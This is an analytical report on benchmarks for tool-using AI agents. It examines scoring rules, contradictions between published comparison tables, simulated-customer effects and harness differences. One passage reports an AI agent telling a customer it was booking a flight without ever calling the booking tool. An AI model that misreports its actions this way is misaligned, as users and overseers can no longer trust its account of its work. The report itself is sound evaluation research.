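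On tasks combining food and hotels, all 12 models failed all 720 runs, although ten of them made at least 84% of the reference calls. The reference plans should be checked before the failures are blamed on the models, because a plan could, for example, require an argument value that the simulated user never mentions. If that were the cause, the decline in performance as tasks cover more subjects would partly reflect a fault in the benchmark.

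An all-or-nothing rule also penalises long plans. If an agent gets each call right 95% of the time, independently, it will pass 63% of nine-call tasks and 51% of 13-call tasks, whether or not the tasks cross subjects. On the 11-subject tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 made 85% of the reference calls and reproduced 63% of the reference outputs, but it passed none of the tasks. The developers could isolate the effect of combining subjects by running the parts of each mixed task separately and checking whether the combined score is lower than expected from the separate scores.

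### A Gemma agent with a Gemma customer

The ranking of the models in *T1-Bench* is surprising. Pass^3 is the share of tasks that a model passed in all three runs:

| Agent model | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.3% | 41.1% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 56.0% | 28.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.0% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.7% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.0% | 21.0% |

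Gemma 4 31B, Google's open-weight model, leads on both measures. Even E2B, the smallest Gemma in the test, has a higher pass@3 than Opus, though it is less consistent. Gemma 4 26B simulates the user in every conversation and also acts as the judge.

The judge can't have produced this lead, because it only rates helpfulness and coherence and the pass rule doesn't use its ratings. Leaving those ratings out was a good decision. In one run, GPT-5.4 nano told a customer that it was booking a flight but never called the booking tool. The judge gave the run five out of five, and the pass rule failed it.

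The simulated user could still affect the results because it rephrases the goal, and an agent from the same model family may be better at recovering the details from that wording. A language model also determines when the user's goal is complete and the conversation should end. If it ends the conversation before the last reference call, the agent fails.

The hotel-only results fit this suspicion. The four Gemma models each passed between 80% and 92% of those tasks at least once, while none of the other eight models passed more than 40%. Hotel-only tasks account for 18 of the 56 tasks by which Gemma 4 31B leads Opus overall. But the Gemma models may share a way of calling the hotel tools that happens to match the reference plans. GPT-OSS 120B scored 95% on tasks that combine hotels with rental cars, so models from other families could do well with the same customer.

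A model can also match the reference plans closely and still fail. On the tasks about flights, hotels, cars and attractions, Gemma 4 31B made 97% of the reference calls and reproduced 98% of the outputs but passed none of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made slightly fewer of the reference calls but passed 65% of the tasks. One recurring difference in an argument would be enough to cause Gemma's result.

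The reasoning settings, which are unrelated to the customer, may also explain some of the ranking. GPT-5.4 ran with low reasoning effort and the GPT-OSS models ran with high effort, which is a plausible reason why GPT-5.4 finished 18 points behind GPT-OSS 120B.

A fair test would run each agent on the same tasks with customers from several model families, and give comparable models the same reasoning effort. For Gemma and Claude, the effect of sharing a family would be

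(G_G − G_C) − (C_G − C_C)

The large letter is the agent and the subscript is the customer, so G_C is the Gemma agent's pass rate with a Claude customer. The subtraction removes each agent's general strength and each customer's general difficulty. A result near zero would mean that Gemma's lead doesn't depend on having a related model play the customer. A clearly positive result would mean that some of the lead comes from the choice of simulator.

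## Where published comparison tables disagree

Seven comparison tables published between March 2024 and June 2026 cover many of the same benchmarks, so readers can check one team's marks against another's. The tables agree on most of the marks they share, but they contradict each other on some basic facts, such as whether an evaluator looks at what the tools did.

A table is easier to check if the text explains its headings. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) does this for three of its table's four columns. API-Bank, for example, has tools that change a database but gets no tick for "state dependency" because, the paper explains, it doesn't study the effect of such dependencies. Readers may find that standard too strict, but they can apply it themselves.

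| Table | Columns with ticks | Explained in the text | Ticks for other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|:---:|
| m&m's, March 2024 | Real multimodal inputs, verified by people, all tools executable, multimodal models | Some | About 3 of 16 |
| GTA, July 2024 | Real-world requests, deployed tools, multimodal inputs, human-annotated tool chains, execution result evaluation | Three of five | 10 of 25 |
| ToolSandbox, August 2024 | State dependency, conversational, interactive, human-authored ground truth | Three of four | 4 of 12 |
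| T1, May 2025 | The five columns that this report examines | None | 24 of 40 |
| MCP-Bench, 2025 | MCP ecosystem, fuzzy requests, grounding in evidence, many goals, cross-domain work | Most, by example | 2 of 25 |
| TRAJECT-Bench, 2026 | Practical tools, large and diverse toolset, trajectory structure, trajectory scaling, trajectory-aware metrics, query difficulty, tool selection, agentic evaluation | Most | 12 of 48 |
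| T1-Bench, June 2026 | Human annotations, execution results, multi-turn planning, multi-domain planning, trajectory verifiability, user simulation | None | 46 of 72 |

The GTA figure is for the paper's November 2024 revision. A few headings are reconstructions because PDF text extraction merged or dropped the originals. These are "fuzzy requests" and "grounding in evidence" in MCP-Bench's table, and the two kinds of planning in T1-Bench's.

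In six of the seven tables, only the paper's own benchmark has a tick in every column. In the seventh, from the T1-Bench paper, both T1-Bench and GAIA-2, a successor to GAIA, have all six ticks.

### How GTA's columns became T1's

The captions of the GTA and T1 tables are almost the same. Wang and colleagues wrote "Comparison of benchmarks for the LLM-based agent system", and Chakraborty and colleagues wrote "Comparison of datasets for the LLM-based agent systems". Like the shared rows and headings, this suggests that the T1 team started from GTA's table. T1-Bench continues the line:

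| GTA | T1 | T1-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world user queries | | |
| Real deployed tools | Deployed tools | |
| Multimodal context inputs | | |
| Human annotated tool chains | Human annotated tool planning | Human annotations |
| Execution result evaluation | Execution result evaluation | Execution result |
| | Multi-turn context planning | Multi-turn planning (probably) |
| | Multi-domain tool planning | Multi-domain planning (probably) |
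| | | Trajectory verifiability |
| | | User simulation |

T1 seems to have used the revised version of GTA. GTA's comparison table gave m&m's two ticks in July 2024 and four by November. T1's table shares three columns with GTA's and gives m&m's a tick in all three, which could not have come from the July version because it had only two.

Some of GTA's columns may come from m&m's, whose table records whether the inputs are really multimodal, whether all the tools can run, and whether people verified the queries. GTA cites m&m's and has three columns that cover similar ground, although any team working on image tasks might have picked the same properties. The wording about people changed from "verified" in m&m's to "annotated" in GTA and T1, and then to "human annotations" of any kind in T1-Bench. The plans in m&m's came from a program and were only checked by people, which fits "verified"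 better than "annotated", but m&m's still has the tick in T1's table.

GTA and T1 each have a full row of ticks in their own paper's comparison table, but neither meets all of the other's criteria. GTA lacks a tick for multi-domain planning in T1's table. T1 has no images, so it would not get a tick for multimodal inputs in GTA's table. A note under GTA's table defines real-world requests as ones that help people in real life and don't reveal the steps or tools, and the text adds that humans must have designed them. T1 might not get that tick either, because its dialogues began as drafts by Llama 3.3 70B.

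The same thing happened to T1 a year later. The table in *T1-Bench* gives T1 no tick for user simulation, one of the features T1-Bench added. The GTA team also changed its list of what other benchmarks lack. In 2024, it objected to AI-generated requests, single-step tasks, dummy tools and text-only interaction. In *GTA-2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeat the objections to AI-generated requests and dummy tools, but replace the other two with "limited system-level coordination". Their new benchmark adds open-ended workflows.

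### Counting agreements

Counting agreements between the tables requires deciding which columns describe the same property. T1's table can serve as the common reference because it shares at least one benchmark and one property with each of the other six.

GTA's table is the hardest to compare because the extracted text keeps the number of ticks in each row but not their positions. The totals still establish a minimum number of disagreements:

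| Benchmark | GTA: ticks in all five columns | T1: ticks in the three shared columns | Cells that must differ |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| APIBench | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ToolBench | 1 | 2 | At least 1 |
| API-Bank | 2 | 3 | At least 1 |
| GAIA | 3 | 2 | None for certain |
| m&m's | 4 | 3 | None for certain |
| GTA | 5 | 3 | 0 |

For APIBench, ToolBench and API-Bank, T1's table has one more tick per benchmark in the three shared columns than GTA's has in five, so the tables must disagree on at least one shared cell in each of these rows. (API-Bank's third tick in T1's table is the one that is only probable.) Based on the totals alone, the tables could disagree on anywhere from 3 to 11 of the 18 shared cells.

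In the GTA paper, Wang and colleagues describe most earlier benchmarks as relying on AI-generated requests and present GAIA as the main exception. ToolBench, API-Bank and m&m's therefore presumably lack the tick for real-world requests, while GAIA has it. ToolBench and API-Bank work mainly with text, so they presumably also lack the tick for multimodal inputs. Wang and colleagues also say that GTA has deployed tools and GAIA doesn't. On these assumptions, which could be checked against the printed table, there are three disagreements, or four if GAIA's other two ticks include the one for multimodal inputs.

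T1-Bench's table has three columns of marks under merged headings that contain the words "execution result" and "tool planning". The six benchmarks that also appear in T1's table all have ticks in the first column, as they do in T1's execution column. The second column matches T1's multi-turn column exactly. The third is therefore probably multi-domain planning.

| Table compared with T1's | Matching properties | Shared cells | Agree | Disagree |
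|---|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| m&m's | Tools that run | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GTA | Deployed tools, human annotation, execution results | 18 | 14 or 15 | 3 or 4 |
| ToolSandbox | Conversation, human-written solutions | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| MCP-Bench | Tasks across domains | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| TRAJECT-Bench | Practical or deployed tools | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| T1-Bench | Human annotation, execution results, multi-turn planning, multi-domain planning | 24 | 22 | 2 |
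| Total | | 52 | 45 or 46 | 6 or 7 |

In the count, entries for ToolEval, the evaluator that came with ToolBench, are counted as ToolBench, and entries for Gorilla as APIBench. The mark for ToolBench in the m&m's table is garbled and is counted as a tick.

Much of the 87% or 88% agreement comes from tables that aren't independent. T1 and T1-Bench share authors, and in four of the other cells a team describes its own benchmark. Without these, 24 cells remain, with four or five disagreements, or about one in five. The disagreement rate among independent marks may be higher, because the T1 team could have copied some of GTA's marks instead of checking each benchmark again.

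Marks can also be wrong where the tables agree. T1 and T1-Bench both list Toolformer as having human annotations, and GTA and m&m's as having multi-turn planning. As discussed in earlier sections, T1's marks for all three have little support, and repeating them a year later in T1-Bench adds no evidence.

### The contradictions

Several papers also contradict another team's table in their text. These are the clearest conflicts in the tables and texts together:

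| Benchmark | Property | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIBench | Execution check | T1 | GTA |
| APIBench | Real tools | TRAJECT-Bench ("practical") | T1 ("deployed") |
| GAIA | Execution check | T1 | m&m's (text) |
| ToolBench | Execution check | T1 | m&m's (text), probably GTA |
| GTA, m&m's | Multi-domain planning | T1-Bench (probably) | T1 |
| BFCL | Multi-turn conversations | MCP-Bench (text), T1-Bench (probably) | ToolSandbox |
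| BFCL | Scores for the path of calls | T1-Bench ("trajectory verifiability") | TRAJECT-Bench |
| τ-bench | End-state check | Sierra, MCP-Bench (text) | ToolSandbox (text) |
| τ²-bench | Execution check | Sierra | T1-Bench (probably) |

These conflicts arise mainly because two teams defined the same property differently, they looked at different versions of a benchmark, or one of them made a mistake.

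### Different meanings

*m&m's* and T1 describe GAIA differently, but both are accurate under different definitions of "execution". The text of *m&m's* groups GAIA with benchmarks that contain correct plans but "fail to support evaluating plans' execution results". GAIA supplies no tools, so nobody can run its plans with GAIA alone. T1's tick presumably refers to GAIA's check on the final answer.

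Similarly, the *m&m's* paper says the evaluation of ToolLLaMA, the model from the ToolBench paper, covers "only the *plans*". ToolBench doesn't compare runs with stored results, so it has an execution check only if ChatGPT's verdict on a run counts as one.

For APIBench, Gorilla's benchmark, the two tables use different headings. *TRAJECT-Bench* ticks Gorilla under "practical tools", meaning services that do real-world jobs, and Gorilla's machine-learning models qualify. T1 leaves Gorilla blank under "deployed tools", which is also right because the scored test doesn't run those models.

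"Trajectory" also has at least two meanings. *TRAJECT-Bench* separately scores an agent's choice of tools, their order and their arguments, and its table lists BFCL as having no such metrics. BFCL checks the path in some conversations, but only as part of a pass-or-fail result. That may be enough to count as "trajectory verifiability" in T1-Bench's table, but the surrounding text doesn't define the term.

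The tables disagree about multi-domain planning because the teams count different things as domains. T1's domains are subjects such as flights and hotels. T1-Bench's table gives GTA four domains and m&m's three "functional domains", which matches the number of tool types in each benchmark. GTA has perception, operation, logic and creativity tools, and m&m's has machine-learning models, image-processing modules and public services. An agent that reads prices from a photographed menu and adds them up uses two of GTA's tool types, but the task has only one subject, a restaurant bill.

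If we have read its merged headings correctly, T1-Bench's table is inconsistent about what counts as a domain. It lists TravelPlanner as having one domain but also ticks multi-domain planning for it, which would require counting parts of a trip as separate domains.

### Different ways of counting

The numbers in comparison tables depend on definitions, just as the ticks do. Wang and colleagues list MCP-Bench with 28 domains, but they also say that its 28 servers span 11 functional domains. The table thus counts each server as a domain. If it counted functional domains, MCP-Bench would lead τ-bench by 11 to 2 instead of 28 to 2.

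Counts of tools vary even more. Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Chat)*, which describes the ToolComp benchmark, notes in its comparison that APIBench technically uses only three tools but offers hundreds of APIs. The three tools are presumably its three collections of machine-learning models. *DeepAgent* (2025), which tests an agent on several older benchmarks, lists 73 APIs for API-Bank, while Wang and colleagues list 53 in the GTA paper.

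| Benchmark | Lower count | Higher count | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | 53 (GTA) | 73 (ToolSandbox, DeepAgent) | An older and a newer version |
| APIBench | 3 (Scale AI) | 1,645 (Gorilla) | Collections or the models in them |
| ToolBench | 3,451 (m&m's, MCP-Bench) | 16,464 (ToolLLM) | Tools or the APIs that belong to them |
| BFCL | 24 (MCP-Bench) | 1,193 (ToolSandbox) | Different versions or parts |
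| τ-bench | 24 (ToolSandbox) | 28 (MCP-Bench) | Perhaps tools that both domains share |

The higher tool count for τ-bench, 28, is the sum of the shop's 15 tools and the airline's 13. Counting any shared tools only once would give a lower total.

The meaning of "turn" can vary even within one paper. Lu and colleagues describe ToolEval's requests as single-turn but list an average of 7.53 turns for the benchmark. That average probably includes exchanges between the agent and its tools. A reader who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that ToolEval contains long conversations with users.

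### Different versions

The GTA paper gives 53 tools for API-Bank, but Lu and colleagues counted 73 in 2024. The two counts probably come from different versions, because the number of annotated calls also differs. The ToolLLM paper of 2023 gave 568 calls, and *DeepAgent* gives 753. If so, the GTA paper's count was already out of date in 2024.

GTA also changed between versions. The first had 728 tool calls for the same 229 requests, so the average fell from 3.2 calls per request to 2.4. A comparison by task length would rank GTA differently depending on the version used.

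BFCL causes the most trouble because each version changed what it tests. In August 2024, Lu and colleagues did not tick "conversational" for BFCL because its requests had only one turn. That was correct until version 3 added multi-turn conversations the next month. In spring 2025, the conference version of the paper, *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025), still described BFCL as single-turn, which was true of the version it cites but not of the current one.

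MCP-Bench's table lists 24 tools for BFCL v3, but the paper's introduction includes BFCL v3 among benchmarks that "aggregate large collections of APIs". The *TRAJECT-Bench* table also gives BFCL a tick for a large and diverse toolset. Most likely, the 24 tools belong only to the multi-turn part added in version 3, and the "large collections" are the single-turn functions from earlier versions. MCP-Bench's table also lists eight domains for BFCL v3, while T1-Bench's table lists 40 for BFCL and doesn't give a version.

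A table can also change while the benchmark it describes stays the same, or nearly so. GTA's revised table gives m&m's two extra ticks, which may be a correction or may reflect changes to m&m's between July and November 2024. Either way, an author who cited the July table would have repeated a row that GTA later revised.

### Mistakes

Some contradictions remain under any reasonable definition. For example, T1's table gives APIBench a tick for execution, while GTA's table leaves that entry blank. GTA's table is right, for the reasons given in the section on execution checks.

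The clearest mistake outside T1's table concerns τ-bench. In the conference version of their paper, Lu and colleagues write that τ-bench requires an agent's actions "to match a single predetermined sequence", which leaves no room for correcting errors or for other solutions. But Sierra states in the abstract of the τ-bench paper that the benchmark checks the final database, so an agent that looks up the wrong order first can still pass if it then returns the right item. The confusion may come from the list of reference actions that τ-bench stores for each task.

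Lu and colleagues make this mistake in their explanation of the "interactive" column, where τ-bench appears to have a cross, judging by the extracted marks. The mistake is probably the reason for the cross. It also makes ToolSandbox look more unusual than it is, because τ-bench also allows different routes to the same result.

*T1-Bench* seems to repeat the error by giving τ²-bench a cross in what is probably the column for execution results, although τ²-bench runs its tools and checks what they changed. The column might be for a stricter requirement, such as comparing each tool's output with a stored one, as T1-Bench's own pass rule does. But SWE-Bench wouldn't meet that requirement, because its evaluator runs a program's tests after the agent has edited the code and doesn't compare the outputs of the agent's calls. SWE-Bench has a tick in the same column, so τ²-bench should have one too.

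The MCP-Bench paper correctly credits τ-bench with "end-state checks" but misdescribes BFCL v3. Wang and colleagues write that BFCL v3 validates multi-turn work through syntax trees, when it checks the state of the simulated system. The error doesn't appear in MCP-Bench's table because no column covers execution checks.

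## Does a gap in the table show that a new benchmark is better?

A comparison table usually supports an argument that its authors leave partly unstated. The abstract of the GTA paper comes close to stating all of it. Wang and colleagues see "evident gaps" between existing tests and real situations, list the shortcomings of earlier tests and offer GTA as the remedy. In full, the argument would be:

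1. Real tool use has certain properties.
2. A good test of tool use must have all of them.
3. No earlier benchmark has them all.
4. The new benchmark does.
5. So the new benchmark measures tool use better.

A table can only show which benchmarks have which properties, and published tables contradict each other, so some of their marks are wrong. Even if every mark were right, the gap would show only that no other benchmark combines these properties. The new benchmark is better only if a good test needs the whole combination, and no table contains evidence for that.

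### The authors choose the columns

In all seven tables compared in the previous section, the paper's own benchmark has a tick in every column. Any team can achieve this by including one feature that no other benchmark has, adding a column for it, and leaving out columns for whatever its own benchmark lacks. Careful and careless teams both publish full rows, so readers can't use a full row to judge how careful a team was.

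The best reply is that authors can't choose just any column. A travel benchmark in which every city begins with S would be unique, but readers wouldn't take a column for that seriously. The columns in real tables name features that plausibly matter, and someone has to notice which of them earlier benchmarks left out.

A column can suggest that a property matters, but to show that it does, a team has to remove the property and measure the effect. Sierra removed the customer from τ²-bench's telecom tasks, and success rose sharply, so a column for users who react seems to record something important. The evidence for T1's multi-domain column is weaker because its multi-domain tasks also differ from its single-domain tasks in other ways, but a table of ticks would give the two columns equal weight.

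How common each property is in real requests also matters. Many people send an assistant a single message asking for one thing that takes one tool. A benchmark that leaves out such requests would get more ticks than one that includes a realistic share of them.

### Does one test need every property?

A company could test an agent's call format on BFCL, its handling of customers on τ²-bench and its use of live servers on MCP-Atlas. Together, these cover more than any of them does alone, so even if each benchmark in a table lacks something, people may already be able to test everything the table lists by using several of them.

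However, an agent may cope with two difficulties separately and fail when they occur together. Suppose it passes 90% of tasks with live data and 80% of tasks with a customer who reacts. If the two difficulties are independent, it should pass about 72% of tasks that have both. A score of 72% on a combined benchmark would therefore add little, while a score of 50% would reveal a problem that the separate tests missed. T1's conversations about hotels and restaurants may be an example, since Llama 3.3 70B did much worse on them than its separate scores predicted. Revealing such problems is the strongest argument for putting many properties into one benchmark, and a team can check whether its benchmark does this by publishing the separate scores next to the combined one.

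A combined test also makes failures harder to explain. When an agent fails a task with live servers, a simulated customer and an LLM judge, any of the three may have caused the failure instead of the agent. Suppose a server failure spoils 3% of runs, a customer's mistake 6% and a judge's mistake 7%, all independently. A perfect agent would then score 0.97 × 0.94 × 0.93, or about 85%, and readers couldn't tell from the score alone what caused the failures in the other 15% of runs.

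The remedy is to let users turn each property of the benchmark on or off. Testing every combination of five properties would take 32 versions, but the complete version and five others that each lack one property are enough to start with. Narrow tests remain useful because they also help isolate the cause of a failure. A model that can't write a valid call will fail everything else, and a quick test of single calls reveals this.

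### The same ticks, different measurements

Two benchmarks can have identical rows in a table and still give very different results. The original and cleaned-up versions of τ-bench's airline tasks are an example. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google's models, part of the HAL leaderboard, has scores for two models on both versions:

| Model | All 50 tasks | The 26 tasks kept | Implied score on the 24 removed |
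|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 71.8% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.2% | 59.0% | 34% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes the models did equally well on the 26 tasks in both sets of runs. Pro's lead more than doubles, from 5.6 points to 12.8, because the stronger model did no better than the weaker one on the removed tasks. Every property in T1's table is the same for both versions, so a tick can be correct even though some of the tasks behind it are faulty. Faulty tasks are easier to repair than a missing property is to add, which is a reason to publish a benchmark early, but the score is no better until someone does the repairs.

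The ticks in the table also don't show how difficult a benchmark is. According to CodingFleet's *The Two Titans of May 2026*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.2% on MCP-Atlas and GPT-5.5 scored 75.3%. On Toolathlon, which has long tasks involving file systems, communication tools and business applications, they scored 59.9% and 55.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 leads on both, but Toolathlon leaves about twice as much room for improvement.

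GTA-2 combines short tasks inherited from GTA with long, open-ended workflows that end in a finished product. To score a workflow, the evaluator repeatedly breaks the goal into smaller goals until each can be checked. Wang and colleagues report that leading models score below 50% on the short tasks and at most 14.39% on the workflows. A table with columns for GTA-2's advertised features (real user requests, deployed tools and multimodal inputs) would not show how the two parts differ.

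### Variety in the tools' order

A benchmark with 100 tasks may contain only ten different tasks, each repeated in ten versions. Keren and colleagues measure this repetition using only the order of tools in each reference solution, ignoring the customers' names and the wording of requests. One of their measures is the share of short runs of consecutive tools that are distinct. For example, suppose one task needs a flight search, a booking and a cancellation, and another needs a flight search, a booking and an extra bag. The two tasks contain four pairs of neighbouring tools, but both start with search and booking, so only three pairs are distinct and the share is 0.75. The actual measure averages this share over runs of two to six tools.

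People who write benchmarks usually think of a story first and then work out which tools it needs, so they tend to return to the same few patterns. Keren and colleagues' method, TASTE, reverses the order:

1. A simple statistical model proposes sequences of tools. It picks each tool t according to the two before it, with a probability that grows with S⁺ / (S⁻)^λ. S⁺ reflects how often t follows those two tools in sequences that a language model judged plausible, S⁻ how often it does so in implausible ones, and λ sets the weight of the implausible ones. Changing a reservation just after cancelling it, for instance, soon becomes very unlikely.
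2. From 2,000 sequences, a program forms groups of similar ones and keeps a typical member of each. Swapping a direct-flight search for a one-stop search counts as a small difference (0.33), and swapping a tool that reads data for one that changes data counts as a large one (1).
3. A language model writes a customer and database records to fit each sequence. A second agent then tries the task with incomplete hints, to check that it is solvable.
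4. Another model makes the task harder. The customer may become vague, give wrong information or demand something forbidden, and the database may gain decoys, such as a suitable flight with no free seats.

The result is τᶜ-bench, which has the same three domains, tools and numbers of tasks as τ²-bench. It cost $725 to generate. The share of distinct runs of tools rose by up to 111%, so the original tasks were indeed repetitive. Scores fell for nearly every agent. These are for three of the six agents, with Gemini 3 Flash as the customer and the corrected τ²-bench tasks as the original:

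| Agent | Airline, original | Airline, new | Retail, original | Retail, new | Telecom, original | Telecom, new |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 34% | 88% | 44% | 90% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 49% | 92% | 59% | 55% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 64% | 67% | 54% | 81% | 72% |

Keren and colleagues conclude that high scores on existing benchmarks often reflect saturation rather than robust ability. The new scores show that a model near the top of τ²-bench can fail many tasks that use the same tools. But they don't show that variety caused the drop, because the last step deliberately made the tasks harder. In a separate comparison of two agents on airline and retail tasks, that step alone lowered success by 36% to 55%. Gemini 3 Flash's total drop in those two domains was about 50%, so hardening could account for most of it. Publishing every agent's scores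 on the varied tasks before hardening would show how much of the drop came from variety.

The size of the drop also depended partly on which model hardened the tasks. When GPT-5.2 did this instead of Gemini 3 Pro, success fell by only 16% to 37%, and the researchers chose Gemini because its tasks were harder. Real customers are sometimes vague or pushy, but nobody has measured how often they behave like the customers in τᶜ-bench.

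The tasks seem sound. People examined the 15 that no agent solved and found them all valid. The automatic check is a little weaker than it looks. On 86 older retail tasks, nine of them faulty, 97% of the tasks it accepted were valid. But it accepted about 64 of the valid tasks, so it must have accepted about two of the nine faulty ones too. If a generator produced faulty tasks more often than human authors did, more than 3% of the accepted tasks would be faulty.

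### Wasted calls and the mix of tasks

TAE-Bench scores efficiency as well as success. It gives each task a graph of the facts, intermediate results and changes that a solution may need. People built each graph by solving the task independently and then combining their solutions. A call counts as effective if it is the first to establish something in the graph, or if it prepared for a later call that did. Reading the same receipt a second time does not count. The effective interaction rate is the share of effective calls among all calls in an agent's successful runs.

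GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved 28 of the 43 tasks that require working out a strategy, so they are equal by the usual measure. But *Beyond Task Success* reports that Astra made 26.2 calls per task and Kimi made 62.4, with effective rates of 52% and 34%. Kimi also processed about five times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

The number of calls can be misleading as well. On the 148 routine tasks, Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra both solved 138. Terra made more calls (18.6 to Astra's 14.7) but used a third fewer tokens, largely because it sent several calls at once instead of waiting for each result. Terra would therefore suit a buyer who pays by the token, while Astra would suit one whose tools charge for each request. The effective rate also has limits, since a graph can leave out useful exploration and each model's rate covers only the tasks it solved.

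TAE-Bench also shows how much a ranking can depend on the mix of tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 beat Sonnet 5.5 on routine tasks, 77.7% to 66.9%, but lost on strategy tasks, 25.6% to 41.9%. If w is the share of strategy tasks, the two models tie when

0.777 (1 − w) + 0.256 w = 0.669 (1 − w) + 0.419 w

which gives w ≈ 0.40. In TAE-Bench the share is 23%, so Haiku leads overall, by 66% to 61%. With twice as many strategy tasks and the same number of routine ones, the two would be almost level, and with three times as many Sonnet would lead. All of these versions would get the same ticks.

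### The software around the model

TAE-Bench runs all 27 models through the same harness, the software that passes messages and tool calls between a model and its environment. This makes the models easier to compare. But companies use a model together with a harness, and the harness can affect results a lot. Wang and colleagues found that Manus and OpenClaw, two ready-made agent systems, completed substantially more of GTA-2's workflows. Feedback based on the evaluator's checkpoints also helped, though users with open-ended requests rarely have such checkpoints.

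ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, provides a more extreme example. Buntz (2026), in *R&D World*, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% in the company's own harness, which changes two settings. The puzzles differ from tool-use tasks, but the 37-point gap between the two harnesses is larger than most gaps between leading models.

For MCP-Atlas, the difference is smaller but still a problem. CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 82.2% in Anthropic's harness and about 77.8% in the harness from Z.AI, which develops GLM. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 77.0%, so it trails Opus by either about five points or less than one, depending on which Opus score is used.

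### Where the newest models stand

By late 2025, the telecom tasks in τ²-bench had almost stopped being useful for comparing the best models. HackerNoon's *Claude Opus 4.5 Targets Long, Tool-Heavy Tasks in Real Codebases* reports that the model scored 98.2% on them and 88.9% on the retail tasks. There are 114 telecom tasks, so even a far better model could solve only about two more.

Opus 4.5 scored 62.3% on MCP-Atlas at the time. By mid-2026, the best score on the official leaderboard was 83.6%. Part of the rise may be due to changes Scale made in April 2026, when it introduced a better judge, began retrying calls after temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Scale rescored all the models on its leaderboard, so their scores are comparable with one another but not with older published scores.

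The laboratories have since switched to other tests. The results that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 leave out τ²-bench, BFCL and MCP-Atlas but include AutomationBench, a test of complete business workflows. The scores were 41.4% for Astra, 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's *Muse Spark* page also includes AutomationBench, along with JobBench, a test of professional tool use. OpenAI doesn't explain its selection, but AutomationBench separates these models far better than a test on which they would all score near the top.

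Greater difficulty is a good reason for a new benchmark, even if it tests no properties that older ones miss. A harder benchmark with the same ticks in the table as τ²-bench would be more useful for comparing the best models of late 2026. Someone choosing a small, cheap model may still learn plenty from τ²-bench.

### Do rankings change with the benchmark?

A buyer could ignore a property if adding it to a benchmark never changed which model came first. Testing this would require running many models on two versions of a benchmark that differ only in that property, such as whether the user reacts. Sierra's test without a customer comes close, but it covered only two models and also gave the agent extra information.

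Keren and colleagues' results allow a related test, in which a simulated customer is always present but a different model plays the part. Five agents faced both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 as customers, in three domains and on both the original and the new tasks. Five agents form ten pairs, so there are 60 comparisons in which only the customer changes and 60 in which only the tasks change:

| What changed | Pairs that swapped places | Pairs that became tied |
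|---|:---:|:---:|
| The model playing the customer | 12 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| All the tasks | 11 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

Changing the model that plays the customer therefore reordered the agents about as often as replacing every task did. Some of the swaps are probably due to chance, since many pairs of agents had close scores and the airline domain has only 50 tasks. Others are too large to be chance. On the original retail tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 92% when Gemini played the customer and 69% when GPT-5.2 did. In a table with a tick for "user simulation", these two set-ups would look like the same benchmark.

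The same numbers also help test whether agents do better with a customer from their own model family, as T1-Bench's results suggested Gemma might. For Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, the effect of sharing a family, calculated with the formula from the section on domains, averages about −13 points over the three domains and two sets of tasks. If anything, these agents did slightly worse with customers from their own family. Gemma may still benefit from a shared family, but not every agent does.

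Even when the benchmark stays the same, a model's first place can be weakly supported. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards covering language, vision, audio and other fields. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better average also won on more than 60% of the component tests, whether its lead was more than a fifth as large as the variation between those tests, and whether it would keep its lead if a fifth of them were removed. In more than half of the pairs, the leading model failed at least one of these checks. On a 57-subject exam, such failures were about as common with seven subjects as with all 57.

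A high failure rate is more likely when a model has three chances to fail, and a model can be the better choice without passing every test. But T1-Bench has a similar weakness, since about a third of Gemma 4 31B's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 comes from hotel-only tasks. Adding more tasks doesn't solve this if they resemble the old ones.

### A more useful table

A better table would replace each tick with a defined grade and a source. It would also record the version, the number of independent tasks, how often the evaluator is wrong and how much scores vary. This is what such a table could hold for τ²-bench's retail tasks:

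| Entry | τ²-bench retail | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Tasks from 2025; corrections followed in March 2026 | Sierra |
| Tools | Coded: programs that work on an invented shop's database | Sierra |
| Reference plan | Stored, and used to produce the expected end state | Keren and colleagues |
| What decides a pass | The end state, plus checks on messages | Vaghasiya and colleagues |
| User | A language model that reacts; serious errors in 12% of 50 conversations | Sierra |
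| Subjects per task | One | Sierra |
| Independent tasks | At most 114 | Keren and colleagues |
| Faulty tasks | 9 of 86 before correction | Keren and colleagues |
| Evaluator error | 7% false negatives and 3% false positives, in 112 runs of one agent | Vaghasiya and colleagues |
| Repeated runs | On the older τ-bench, GPT-4o passed 61% once and under 25% eight times out of eight | Sierra |
| Different customer models | GPT-5.2 passed 92% or 69% | Keren and colleagues |
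| Agent that does nothing | 6% on the older τ-bench | Zhu and colleagues |
| Real people as customers | GPT-5.2 passed 64% of runs on the older τ-bench, retail and airline together | Zhou and colleagues |

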